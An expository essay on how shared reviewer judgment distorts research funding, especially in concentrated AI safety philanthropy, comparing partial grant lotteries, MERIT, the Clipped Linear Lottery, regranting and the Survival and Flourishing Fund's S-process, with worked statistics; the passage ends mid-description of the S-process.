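# Grant lotteries, impact certificates and retroactive funding as remedies for shared judgment among funders

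## How shared judgment shapes a field's grants

Grant lotteries, impact certificates and retroactive funding are three ways to fund research that rely less than usual on reviewers' advance opinions of proposals. In a grant lottery, reviewers remove the weak proposals, and a random draw decides among some of the rest. Retroactive funding pays for work already done, with the amount based on a judgment of its results. An impact certificate is a tradable claim on a project's impact. An investor buys it early and hopes to sell it to a retroactive funder once the results are known.

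When a few people, or people who think alike, judge most of the proposals in a field, their mistakes repeat across the field's grants. Grant lotteries, impact certificates and retroactive funding are possible remedies. A more conventional one is to find judges who differ more from one another. The choice is somewhat urgent in AI safety, where a single organisation supplied most of the philanthropic money in 2025.

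### How funders decide

A typical research funder invites written proposals and sends each one to several reviewers to score. A panel combines the scores into a ranking and funds from the top down until the budget runs out. The funding line is the score or rank above which proposals get money.

Stanford Impact Labs describes a two-stage review in *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding*. Generalists read more than 70 letters of interest a year against a shared rubric and shortlist roughly 15, which subject experts then examine more closely. The generalists have little time for each proposal, often work outside their expertise and interpret the rubric differently from one another, so the first stage introduces some noise.

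Other funders use a fixed score as the threshold for approving grants. According to *Our grantmaking process*, one investigator at the AI Risk Mitigation Fund assesses an application, writes up the assessment and gives the application a score from −5 to +5. Colleagues may then read the application and the write-up and add their own scores. The fund approves the grant if the average clears a threshold, probably between 2.5 and 3. The Long-Term Future Fund, the older fund from which it split off, worked the same way. Its threshold had historically been between 2.0 and 2.5 but was 2.9 when it published *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023), a post showing donors which projects it could fund at different budgets. Because colleagues see the investigator's opinion before forming their own, an error can easily spread.

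Alignment researchers work on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and on detecting when they do not. One problem they study is scalable oversight, which the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes as correctly rewarding intended behaviour even when that behaviour is beyond people's ability to judge efficiently. Proposals in this field are hard to assess. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) points out that much safety research involves forecasting the risks of future systems, or attributing beliefs and intentions to models, and that no clean metric exists for either. A reviewer who backs the wrong idea may therefore not find out for years, if ever.

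### Noise and shared error

The usual reason for having a panel is that an average judgment is more accurate than an individual one. *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges* (Ariely, Au and colleagues, 2000) states that the average of several judges' probability estimates is usually better than the individual estimates. The size of the improvement depends on why the judges make errors.

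Suppose each reviewer's score equals the proposal's true merit plus an error. Some errors are private, as when a reviewer is tired, skips a page or dislikes the applicant's prose. These differ from one reviewer to the next, so they tend to cancel when the scores are averaged. Other errors are shared, because the reviewers have the same training, assumptions or information. If every reviewer wrongly believes that a certain technique will fail on larger models, the average of ten scores will underrate a proposal to use it about as much as a single score would.

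The arithmetic is short. Let there be n judges, let each judge's error have variance s², and let r be the correlation between the errors of any two of them. The variance of the sum of the errors is ns² from the judges taken singly plus n(n − 1)rs² from the pairs. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the panel's average error:

s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The same quantity can be written as rs² + (1 − r)s²/n. The second term is the private noise, which shrinks as the panel grows. The first term does not contain n, so enlarging the panel does not reduce it.

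A panel of m fully independent judges would have a variance of s²/m. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for m gives the effective number of judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten judges with a correlation of r = 0.5 give the funder the equivalent of 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent opinions. A hundred such judges would give 1.98. As the number of judges grows, the figure approaches but never exceeds 1/r, which is 2 here.

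| Judges on the panel | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.98 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | none | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

Suppose each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of one point on a funder's scoring scale. The error in the average of ten reviewers' scores would then have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points if their errors were independent, and about 0.7 points if their errors were correlated at 0.5. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund expects to set its funding threshold within a range only half a point wide.

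*Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) traces the idea of an equivalent number of independent experts to a 1985 analysis by Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler, and adds that the contribution of each additional expert often becomes negligible. In the paper's own model, the main source of correlation is the cues that judges use. When those cues are correlated, judges who weigh them differently still reach similar verdicts. Grant reviewers are in a similar position when an applicant's publications, employer and references all reflect the opinion of the same small community.

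Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect of shared judgment on a task with a standard of correctness. Nine AI language models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, over 1,000 items, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had a mean correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.18 independent votes, with a ceiling of about 2.6 for any number of similar models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, but nine independent judges of the same individual accuracy should have reached about 94%. More sophisticated vote weighting recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. The 0.39 correlation is specific to language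 models and provides little evidence about human grantmakers, but the example shows how a panel that looks varied can add almost nothing to its best member.

The formula applies to one proposal at a time. Across a portfolio, private noise makes a funder reject some good projects and fund some poor ones, without any pattern, and a rejected applicant has a fair chance with the next funder. But a shared belief shifts judgments of every proposal of a certain type in the same direction, at every funder whose reviewers hold it. If nobody funds a line of work, it produces no results that might change the reviewers' minds.

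The r in the formula is the correlation between reviewers' errors, which is different from how much they agree. Two good reviewers will often agree because both can see that a proposal is good. To separate shared insight from shared error, funders would have to know which verdicts were right, and they seldom do, since many of the projects they reject never take place.

### Where the money comes from in AI safety

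Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, keeps a running list of funders in AI safety, a field that includes policy work and training programmes as well as alignment research. The 2025 amounts in this list, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, updated 1 November), add up to about $566 million. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, accounts for $409 million of that, or 72%.

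| Funder | Main source of money or role | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409M | $1,000M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | Advises large donors | $60M | $200M |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | Pools over a dozen donors | not given | $100M |
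| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz | $35M | $64M |
| Seven smaller funders | Various | about $32M | about $138M |
| Total | | about $566M | about $1,850M |

These numbers are rough. Manifund warns that some money appears twice, for example when one listed funder gives through another, and many entries are best guesses from public statements. The $1 billion expected from Coefficient Giving is its allocation to catastrophic risks, and the $200 million for Longview comes from a hiring page it has since taken down. If the forecasts are right, Coefficient Giving's share will fall to about 54% in 2026 even though its spending will more than double.

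The list also has more names than separate sources of money. Moskovitz's fortune is the main source behind Coefficient Giving. It also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its 2026 main round, and it helps fund Lightcone Commons, a new joint funding round. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, backs both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Some of the judges also overlap. Caleb Parikh evaluates proposals for Lightcone Commons and advises the Transformative AI Fund. JueYan Zhang runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. Manifund also notes that Coefficient Giving usually finds its grants through its own research instead of through applications, so a blind spot there can exclude a project before any reviewer scores it.

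Coefficient Giving has raised the problem itself. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), written by its staff, described the organisation and its largest partner as a concentrated share of the field's philanthropy and said that "others can correct our blind spots and make new bets." As an example, the article said that Coefficient Giving had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work, and was glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making independent grants there. The article was meant to attract donors, so the staff had a reason to stress the value of newcomers. Their admission of a specific mistake is still good evidence that one organisation's misjudgment held back money from technical research, and that a funder with a different view partly made up for it.

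Concentration of money suggests shared error but does not measure it. Coefficient Giving has 43 grant staff on teams focused on AI, and they may disagree with one another a good deal, while a dozen funders with separate bank accounts may all rely on the same few advisers. Overlapping choices don't prove shared error either. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR.AI names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters of its safety research. That overlap could arise because the three funders share a mistake or because each independently found a strong organisation.

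### How far alignment's judges agree

A direct test would have grantmakers from several funders score the same proposals without conferring, and would later compare the scores with results. No alignment funder appears to have published such a test, but three smaller exercises come close.

Baig and colleagues ran the most careful study. They wanted to know whether AI models can judge safety research, so they first measured how well people do. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety scored 135 proposals, with four researchers scoring each. An AI model had written the proposals in answer to set questions about safety research. The researchers scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected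 by chance. After discussion, the match rose to 68% when only judgments held with strong confidence were counted. This figure compares researchers from different discussion pairs, so partners persuading each other cannot explain it. Discussion alone did not help either, since agreement afterwards was 49% across all confidence levels. On a final set of 92 pairs of proposals, filtered for confident verdicts and wide gaps in score, estimated agreement was 77%.

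The researchers agreed 53% of the time. They would have agreed much more often if a common prejudice had dominated their scores, so on its face this counts against the worry about shared judgment. Judging from recordings of the discussions, 17% of disagreements came from someone misreading the proposal and 9% from someone not knowing the earlier literature. These are individual errors, which extra reviewers would average out. Another 23% came from different empirical assumptions, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

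But the design could detect only some kinds of shared error. The questions behind the proposals came either from projects pitched in one company's fellowship programme or from the study's own authors. All the proposals were for empirical safety research, and they had already passed several rounds of filtering. If the whole field shared a belief about which kinds of research deserve money, that belief would have shaped what entered the pool but would not have shown up in the scores. The raters were researchers from two institutions, not grantmakers.

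For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers estimated how valuable the larger of those grants had turned out to be, relative to one another. When they worked alone, the same person's ranges for a grant often did not overlap if the method of asking changed. After an hour's group discussion, the participants' estimates mostly agreed. Sempere suggests that they had either acquired the same knowledge or yielded to social pressure and groupthink, and counts the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy. Some of the agreement was also easy to reach because the ranges were wide; one participant's range for one grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. The six were friends and colleagues whose judgment Sempere trusted, and many small funders find their reviewers the same way. Repeating the exercise with a second, separate group,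 as proposed, would have helped to tell the two explanations apart.

A broader survey suggests that disagreement follows specialty. For *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander asked readers with experience in alignment, and especially in grantmaking, to put relative values on things a funder might buy. The 50 usable answers gave a median of $125,000 for one additional technical alignment researcher, though estimates varied widely. A reader who reanalysed the data found that support for policy work, for outreach and for technical research each tended to cluster. If that pattern holds among grantmakers, their errors would be strongly correlated within a camp and less so between camps. A funder who hires from one camp would then face the formula's low ceiling without noticing.

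The evidence doesn't establish r for alignment grants. People's readings of individual proposals contain substantial private noise, but how far they share assumptions about the whole field is an open question. A partial lottery chooses at random among the proposals that pass review, regranting gives the decision to different people, and retroactive funding lets the funder decide after the work is done. Impact certificates leave the early decision to investors.

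## The case for drawing lots among fundable proposals

In a partial lottery, the proposals that pass review form the fundable pool, and the funder draws the winners from it at random. Florence filled public offices in a similar way in the 14th century. Officials screened the candidates and drew names from those who qualified, which made it harder for rich families to accumulate power, according to the Wikipedia article *Funding by lottery*. The article traces the idea of funding science by lot to *Chance and grants*, a one-page piece by Greenberg in the *Lancet* (1998).

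### Rankings near the funding line

Two American microbiologists, Fang and Casadevall, made the best-known case in *Research Funding* (2016), which discusses the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH ranks applications in the usual way. When it designed its system, it could fund more than half of them, but by 2016 some of its institutes could fund only about 10%. A lower success rate gives each reviewer more power, because one bad score is often enough to push a proposal below the funding cutoff. Reviewers usually serve for four years, so a few people can steer a field for a long time.

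Fang and Casadevall call the existing funding system "in essence a lottery without the benefits of being random." They accept that experts can identify infeasible or badly conceived proposals but doubt that experts can rank the good ones, partly because scores among the best-rated NIH grants had barely predicted which would be most productive.

Their alternative has two stages. Reviewers first sort applications into those with merit and those without. If the budget covers 10% of applications, the group with merit might contain the top 20% to 30%, which gives each application in it between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance. A computer then draws the winners. Losing applications enter the next draw unchanged four months later, and each researcher may enter only one application per draw. Fang and Casadevall think applicants would find bad luck easier to accept than a verdict that their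 work lacked merit. The odds would also show the public how much good research goes unfunded, whereas a ranking lets people believe that the best work always gets funded.

*Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (Avin, 2018) uses Australian data to show how many decisions lie near the funding line. In 2009, panels of seven to eleven reviewers scored 2,705 medical research proposals. Nicholas Graves and colleagues later resampled each panel's scores many times to see how far the average might have moved by chance. About 9% of proposals landed above the funding line every time, 61% landed below it every time, and the other 29% landed above it in some resamples and below it in others. Avin compares a panel's deliberation over this middle group to a lottery machine, since the process is complex and unpredictable, but it costs more than a draw and does not look random to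 the applicants.

A lottery could also save applicants some work. When funders rank proposals, researchers near the cutoff have a reason to keep polishing theirs, but in a draw with equal odds, more polish doesn't help once a proposal is good enough to enter. The University of Washington (2019) reported that Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom used contest theory, the economics of competing for prizes, to argue that partial lotteries could free professors from constantly applying for grants. The saving could be large. Avin cites a survey estimating that Australian researchers spent 550 working years on proposals for a single medical funding round in 2012, with salary costs equal to 14% of the funder's budget.

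Random error in the scores is a weak reason for a lottery on its own. If errors are purely random, the proposal with the higher average is still slightly more likely to be the better one, and a draw ignores that information. Statisticians made this objection in 1998, when Boyle proposed lotteries for selecting people for schools and jobs. According to Avin, Boyle had several answers. Above a certain level, higher scores may stop predicting better performance. The test may also be systematically biased against certain kinds of candidate. And an organisation may do better with varied recruits than with very similar ones, even if each of the similar recruits was the best individual choice.

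Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, prove a general form of the statisticians' objection. If a funder knows the probability model that links true quality to review scores, some non-random choice always has at least as high an expected value as a lottery. Anyone who argues that a lottery would lead to better research must therefore point to something the funder's model leaves out. Shared error is a good candidate because it does not show up as disagreement in the scores.

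### A preference that every reviewer shares

Avin compares reviewers who share an error to rulers with the same wrong markings. In *Selecting applications for funding* (2014), the philosopher Donald Gillies proposes that such shared errors can come from "researcher narcissism", in which researchers believe fairly strongly that their own approach is the most promising. They had reasons for choosing it, they spend their time with people who chose it too, and their careers benefit if it succeeds. Suppose that 70% of a field's reviewers work on one research programme and 10% on each of three others, and that everyone gives an extra point to proposals from their own programme. Averaged over many reviewers, proposals from the mainstream programme gain 0.7 points and those from each minority programme gain 0.1, so minority proposals can lose even if no reviewer is hostile to them.

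The preference also affects what people propose. Gillies quotes James Black, who won a Nobel Prize for work on drug development, as saying that "peer reviewers go for orthodoxy." Young researchers had often told Black that they chose their programmes with this in mind.

A draw with equal odds cannot favour one school of thought among the proposals that enter it. A funder might have ten grants and forty equally good, fundable proposals, twenty using approach A and twenty using approach B. If every reviewer slightly prefers A, a ranking gives all ten grants to A, however many reviewers the funder adds.

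In a uniform draw, each proposal has a 10/40 chance, so B wins 20 × 10/40 = 5 grants on average. The chance that B wins none is the number of ways to pick ten A proposals divided by the number of ways to pick any ten:

C(20, 10) / C(40, 10) = 184,756 / 847,660,528 ≈ 0.02%

B wins between three and seven grants about 94% of the time.

Now suppose the same preference affects the screening, so that all twenty A proposals pass but only five B proposals do. The pool has 25 proposals, and B's expected number of grants falls to 5 × 10/25 = 2. The chance that B wins nothing rises to nearly 6%. If no B proposals pass, B gets nothing. The lottery removes shared error from the choice among proposals that pass the screening, but not from the screening itself.

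A funder that knew about the prejudice could reserve five grants for B instead of holding a lottery. The draw is more useful when nobody has noticed the division between A and B, or when reviewers deny that it matters. Fang and Casadevall make a related point about index funds, which reduce herding by spreading money across the market. A post on the LSE Impact Blog (2019) predicted that a lottery would make funded projects more varied and help unorthodox ones. These arguments assume that A and B are equally good. If the reviewers are right to prefer A, the draw moves half of the money to worse projects.

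### How wide to open the gate

The three proposals differ most in what they let reviewers reject. Gillies wants only a routine check that an application belongs to the field and that the applicants are trained to do research in it. If six applications pass, the funder rolls a die. Reviewers don't assess how promising a project is, because Gillies thinks nobody can. In one of his examples, a field has four research programmes, and the third solves the problem after 20 or 30 years even though it may have looked like one of the least promising at the start. This check leaves little room for a shared preference, but it also admits any poor idea from a properly trained person.

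Fang and Casadevall's gate is much narrower, and reviewers' shared preference can affect which proposals pass it. If the gate admits a fixed share of applications, reviewers still have to rank them. Suppose the forty proposals in the example were the best of 100 applications. Admitting the top 25 would let in twenty A proposals and five B proposals, as in the case above. Admitting the top 20 would exclude B, and admitting the top 30 would give B 3.3 grants on average. A fixed standard of quality would be safer than a fixed share of applications, if reviewers apply the same standard to A and B.

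Avin suggests a compromise in which applicants would write short proposals and reviewers would compare them with past projects. Proposals of known high merit, which Avin expects to be about 10% of the total, would be funded outright. Those of known low merit, perhaps 50% to 60%, would be rejected. Proposals of known medium merit would enter a draw, along with those of *unknown* merit, which are too unlike earlier projects for reviewers to judge. An unfamiliar idea would therefore enter the draw by default, whereas an ordinary panel might mark it down for being unfamiliar. The funder would also tell rejected applicants which past projects the reviewers had relied on. The scheme still depends on reviewers recognising the limits of their knowledge, and Avin warns that a radically new proposal may look incompetent at first.

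### From three tiers to sliding odds

Funders most often divide proposals into three tiers by setting an upper and a lower threshold on reviewers' scores. They fund everything above the upper threshold, reject everything below the lower one and draw lots among the rest with equal odds. Some funders skip the top tier and draw among everything above a single threshold. In a Volkswagen Foundation programme described in Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery*, weak proposals drop out first, a panel picks the strongest for half of the money, and a draw selects the remaining winners.

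These designs leave open where the thresholds should go. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses statistics to find the proposals that its reviewers cannot separate. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, model the score that reviewer j gives to proposal i as a sum:

score = overall average + quality of proposal i + strictness of reviewer j + noise

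Because the same reviewers score many proposals, the model can estimate how strict each one is and correct for it. It then gives a probability that any one proposal is better than any other. From these probabilities the method calculates each proposal's expected rank:

expected rank of i = 1 + the sum, over all other proposals k, of the probability that k is at least as good as i

If a proposal has two rivals, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 of being better, its expected rank is 1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 1.4. The funder lists proposals from best to worst expected rank and draws a provisional funding line at the last one it can afford. Each proposal also has a 50% credible interval, a range of ranks that has a 50% probability of containing its true rank. The funder gives grants to proposals whose intervals lie entirely above the line, rejects those whose intervals lie entirely below it, and may draw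 lots among those whose intervals cross it.

Heyard and colleagues call the 50% figure "a political choice". A wider interval would send more proposals to the draw, and the foundation wanted to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. They applied the method to 79 fellowship proposals that five panels had discussed in February 2020, with 32 fellowships available. Three panels would have needed no draw. In each of the other two, four proposals would have entered a draw for two fellowships, so chance would have settled four of the 32.

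Goldberg and colleagues object that this design randomises without a reason, because it assumes a full probability model, under which a lottery cannot improve the expected result. Their own method, MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k), is meant for funders who don't trust any such model.

MERIT starts from a quality interval for each proposal, which might simply run from its lowest review score to its highest. If one interval lies wholly above another, the first proposal counts as better. If they overlap, either might be better. The intervals therefore permit some rankings and rule out others. MERIT chooses each proposal's probability of funding, pᵢ, so as to do as well as possible under the least favourable ranking that the intervals permit. With k grants to give, it solves

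maximise over p: the minimum, over permitted rankings, of the sum of pᵢ for the proposals ranked in the top k

where the probabilities add up to k. The sum is the expected number of truly top-k proposals that the funder picks.

Suppose, for example, that four proposals compete for two grants. Proposal 1 is clearly better than 3 and 4, but its interval overlaps with that of proposal 2, whose interval overlaps with all the others. Proposal 1 must then be in the true top two, but the other place could belong to 2, 3 or 4. A funder who picks 1 and 2 may find only one of the true top two. MERIT funds 1 for certain and gives 2, 3 and 4 a one-third chance each, so it finds an average of 1⅓ of the true top two, whichever they are. It also never funds a proposal while rejecting a clearly better one, which can happen in a simple draw among proposals above a threshold.

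In the same example, proposals 1 and 2 would each have a one-half chance if there were only one grant. Adding a second grant lowers proposal 2's chance to one third. The Swiss method has the same flaw. When Goldberg and colleagues ran it on real Swiss scores from 2020, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 0.75 to 0.524.

A year later, the same researchers identified a problem with all of these designs, including MERIT, in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026). Small differences in score still matter a great deal at the edge of a tier, although a lottery should make them matter less. In the paper's example, eight proposals compete for two grants. The best proposal wins outright, and the next two each have a one-half chance of winning the second grant. If one reviewer adds one point to the fourth-best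 proposal, it joins the draw and its chance rises from zero to one third, while the other two proposals' chances each fall to one third.

Goldberg and colleagues tested how large such jumps can be by searching real review scores for the one-point change to a single review that most altered a candidate's chance of winning. The scores came from Swiss grant proposals and from two AI conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, where the simulated prize was an oral presentation. The table gives the largest change in one candidate's chance when one in ten candidates wins.

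| Review scores | MERIT | Swiss design |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| NeurIPS 2024 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Swiss grant proposals | 0.47 | 0.92 |

A single point on one review can move a candidate's chance by more than 0.3 under either design. These are the worst cases in each set of scores, and most one-point changes would have a smaller effect. An ordinary ranking is even more sensitive, because one point at the funding line can move a proposal's chance from zero to one.

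Boyle had suggested a partial cure, drawing on the Victorian economist Francis Edgeworth. For an English school exam with places for 25% of pupils, Boyle would have admitted the top 5%, rejected the bottom 55% and held a graduated draw for the 40% between them, divided into four equal bands. Three quarters of the lowest band would survive the first draw and join the band above, three quarters of that combined group would survive the next, and so on upwards. Pupils in the lowest band would have to survive four draws, giving them about a 32% chance of a place, compared with 42%, 56% and 75% in the bands above.

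The Clipped Linear Lottery, which Goldberg and colleagues propose in the 2026 paper, replaces these steps with a straight line. It works as follows:

1. Average each proposal's review scores and convert the result to a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Multiply every average by the same number, the slope.
3. Add the same constant to every result. Count anything below 0 as 0 and anything above 1 as 1, and choose the constant so that the final figures add up to the number of grants.
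4. Treat these figures as the proposals' chances, and draw the winners accordingly.

The paper's example has four proposals and two grants, with a slope of 2 and a constant of −0.6. The two middle proposals have average scores of 0.4 and 0.7, so their chances are 2 × 0.4 − 0.6 = 0.2 and 2 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8. The same formula gives 0 or less for the weakest proposal and 1 or more for the strongest, so their chances are set to 0 and 1. The four chances add up to 2, the number of grants available.

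The slope determines how much the scores count. A very steep slope reproduces an ordinary ranking, and a slope of zero gives everybody the same chance. A small change to one review can change the odds only slightly, and Goldberg and colleagues prove that no equally stable rule can be much better at picking high scorers in the worst case. They measure quality by the review scores themselves, so their result doesn't show that the rule picks good proposals when the scores share an error.

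### How much each design leaves to reviewers

The example with approaches A and B can be applied to each design. Suppose nine reviewers score all forty proposals on the Swiss scale of 1 to 6, and all nine give every A proposal a 5 and every B proposal a 4. The proposals are still equally good, so the whole difference in scores is error that the reviewers share.

| Design | What reviewers settle | What chance settles | B's average share of ten grants |
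|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | Every grant | Ties only | 0 |
| Three tiers, with all forty in the middle | Who enters the draw | Which entrants win | 5 |
| Swiss expected rank | Everything the model can separate | Proposals whose intervals cross the line | 0 |
| MERIT, with lowest-to-highest intervals | Every clear difference | Proposals with overlapping intervals | 0 |
| Clipped Linear, slope 2 | The odds | The result, given the odds | 1 |
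| Clipped Linear, slope ½ | The odds | The result, given the odds | 4 |

The Swiss design and MERIT both hold a draw here, but only among the twenty A proposals. Both estimate uncertainty from disagreement between reviewers, and a shared prejudice produces none. The Swiss model can correct for a reviewer who is stricter than the rest of the panel, but it can't distinguish a preference common to all nine from a real difference in quality. Real scores would scatter more than these, so the intervals would overlap more and B would usually have some chance. Even so, the two designs respond mainly to noise particular to each reviewer, and they are least likely to hold a draw between approaches when reviewers agree.

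Under the Clipped Linear Lottery, the slope determines how much the prejudice affects the chances of funding. The one-point gap between A and B becomes 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A slope of 2 separates their chances by 0.4, giving each A proposal a chance of 0.45 and each B proposal 0.05. A slope of ½, which Goldberg and colleagues used when comparing this lottery with the older designs, gives chances of 0.30 and 0.20. The uniform draw is the only design in the table that ignores the prejudice completely, and it does so only because both approaches passed the initial screening.

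A funder can adjust MERIT for a prejudice, but only if somebody suspects it first. Goldberg and colleagues suggest using earlier experiments to estimate how large a bias might be, such as one against highly original ideas, and setting the intervals accordingly. If the funder extended each B proposal's interval upwards by one point, all forty intervals would overlap and B would again win five grants on average.

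The choice of interval can also matter more than the choice of design, so two funders that both use a lottery could leave very different shares of their decisions to chance. Goldberg and colleagues compared the Swiss design with MERIT on 353 Swiss project proposals. With the Swiss model's own intervals, the Swiss design sent 3.7% of the proposals to the draw (about 13 proposals competing for seven of roughly 106 grants) and MERIT sent 3.4%. When they built the intervals more cautiously, by assuming that a missing score could have been any mark from the lowest to the highest, both designs sent 26.9% to the draw.

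### Responsibility for the result

A funder that draws lots still uses its judgment for most of the process, though donors and taxpayers, who expect it to do so, may see the draw as a refusal. The funder writes the call, chooses the reviewers, sets the standard for entry and fixes the odds, and it can defend each of those decisions in public. It does give up the claim to know which of two similar proposals is better. A panel that ranks them anyway will produce reasons, but if a different panel would have found equally good reasons for the opposite order, the reasons do not explain the result.

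The lottery's supporters also leave some decisions to people. Heyard and colleagues describe their method as decision support and leave people to judge whether a draw is appropriate at all. Fang and Casadevall would let NIH officials fund a researcher who repeatedly qualifies but loses the draw, or a field that bad luck has left short of money. Such exceptions could easily bring the old preferences back, so a funder would need to keep them few and publish its reasons. Avin wants the draw to take place in public, and the Swiss foundation already does this by drawing papers from a glass jar.

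The objection is much stronger when the funder has good grounds to prefer one proposal. Holding a draw then means knowingly accepting a worse result, and fairness to applicants is a poor excuse if the research matters to other people. How often this happens depends on how much reviewers can tell about the proposals in the pool.

A funder that draws lots can still refuse to fund dangerous projects. The draw covers only the proposals that pass the screen, and the screen can include a veto for projects likely to do harm, however good the science. Fang and Casadevall's reviewers could apply this veto as part of their assessment. Gillies's routine check of field and training would miss a competent but dangerous project, so a funder using it would have to add a separate review. To stop reviewers from using the veto to reject unfashionable work, the funder could require them to state what harm the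 project might cause and how, and disallow vetoes based only on a belief that approach B is unlikely to succeed.

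## The case for more independent judges instead of chance

A funder that distrusts its reviewers' consensus can give money to people who disagree with that consensus and let them act alone, instead of relying on chance. In the earlier example of forty equally good proposals, half use approach A, half use approach B, and ten grants are available. Suppose seven of ten judges prefer A by one point and three prefer B by one point. A then scores 0.4 points higher on average, so ranking by average score gives A all ten grants. If each judge awards one grant alone, B gets three, compared with an average of five under a uniform draw.

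The draw funds each kind of proposal roughly in proportion to how many are entered. With separate judges, the split depends on what the judges prefer, so if all ten prefer A, B gets nothing. But in practice proposals are not equally good, and a judge who understands B can look for the best B proposal, which a draw can't do.

### Several large funders

The simplest way to make judges more independent is to have more than one large funder. Jack Lewars, who runs an advisory firm for major donors, would rather see two organisations of Coefficient Giving's present size in 2027 than one twice as big. He sees the coming wealth from AI companies, potentially more than $37 billion, as a rare chance to create a second large funder.

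Lewars compares the present situation to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He thinks the number of funders matters less than whether another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the largest withdrew, and that for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees none could. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. The funder's opinions can therefore shape research before anyone writes a proposal.

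A second funder can act on the minority view when opinion is closely divided. If one organisation's staff lean 60:40 against a line of research and decide together, that research gets no money, just as if they had all opposed it. Lewars wants new funders that can decide such cases the other way. He thinks people hedge against one another's mistakes better in separate organisations than in the same office. He offers no measurements, but the idea is plausible because the estimates of Sempere's six researchers mostly agreed after an hour's discussion.

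Lewars accepts that new foundations would hire experienced grantmakers away from existing ones, make worse grants at first and sometimes pay twice for the same project. He advises donors and manages a fund, so he has an interest in the outcome, and he tells readers to discount his argument for that reason.

### Regranting

Regranting gives several people their own budgets, which they can grant without a committee's agreement. The best-funded trial came from the Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In announcing the programme, the Future Fund (2022) explained that large funders don't always know about the best opportunities. It wanted regrantors with ideas it would otherwise miss and tended to prefer people without easy access to money.

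The programme began with about 20 regrantors and grew to more than 100, with budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. By mid-June 2022 they had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. Most of these (110) were below $50,000, but the 11 largest accounted for about $23 million.

Regranting uses knowledge that doesn't fit into a proposal. A regrantor may have worked with a researcher, or may know that somebody would start a project if offered a salary. Panels and lotteries usually choose among applications, so they miss projects that nobody applies for.

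The regrantors were not fully independent. The Future Fund chose them, and its staff screened each grant for possible harm, conflicts of interest and consistency with the charity's mission, typically within 72 hours. The fund was also less likely to approve grants to organisations that were already standard choices for funders in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. This pushed regrantors away from the existing consensus.

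The fund didn't publish its list of regrantors. This protected them from flattery and from pitches tailored to their tastes, but it made them hard for anyone outside their networks to find. A separate open call partly made up for this. It drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund supported 69 of them.

The Future Fund planned to review the quality of the grants after the trial ended in the autumn. It shut down in November 2022, when FTX collapsed, according to the EA Forum's *Future Fund* page. More than 100 people had been making separate decisions, but they all depended on the same source of money.

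Manifund has used regranting on a smaller scale. It was one of Manifund's three main programmes in 2023, alongside impact certificates and an open call, and the three together allocated $2 million (Manifund, 2024). Manifund makes its grants public, so other donors can spot a mistake or add money. But this also means that one regrantor's opinion can influence the next.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund combines its judges' opinions without averaging them into one ranking. It calls its method the S-process, short for simulation process, and calls its judges recommenders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes a procedure that works roughly as follows:

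1. Each recommender draws a curve for each applicant, showing how valuable further money would be. The first $50,000 might keep a project alive, for example, while the tenth might add little.
2. An algorithm gives the recommenders turns. On each turn, it allocates some of one recommender's money to the applicant for whom that person most values the next dollar.
3. The recommenders discuss the results and revise their curves, and the algorithm runs again.
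4. The funder draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much money to entrust to each, and may adjust the final grants.

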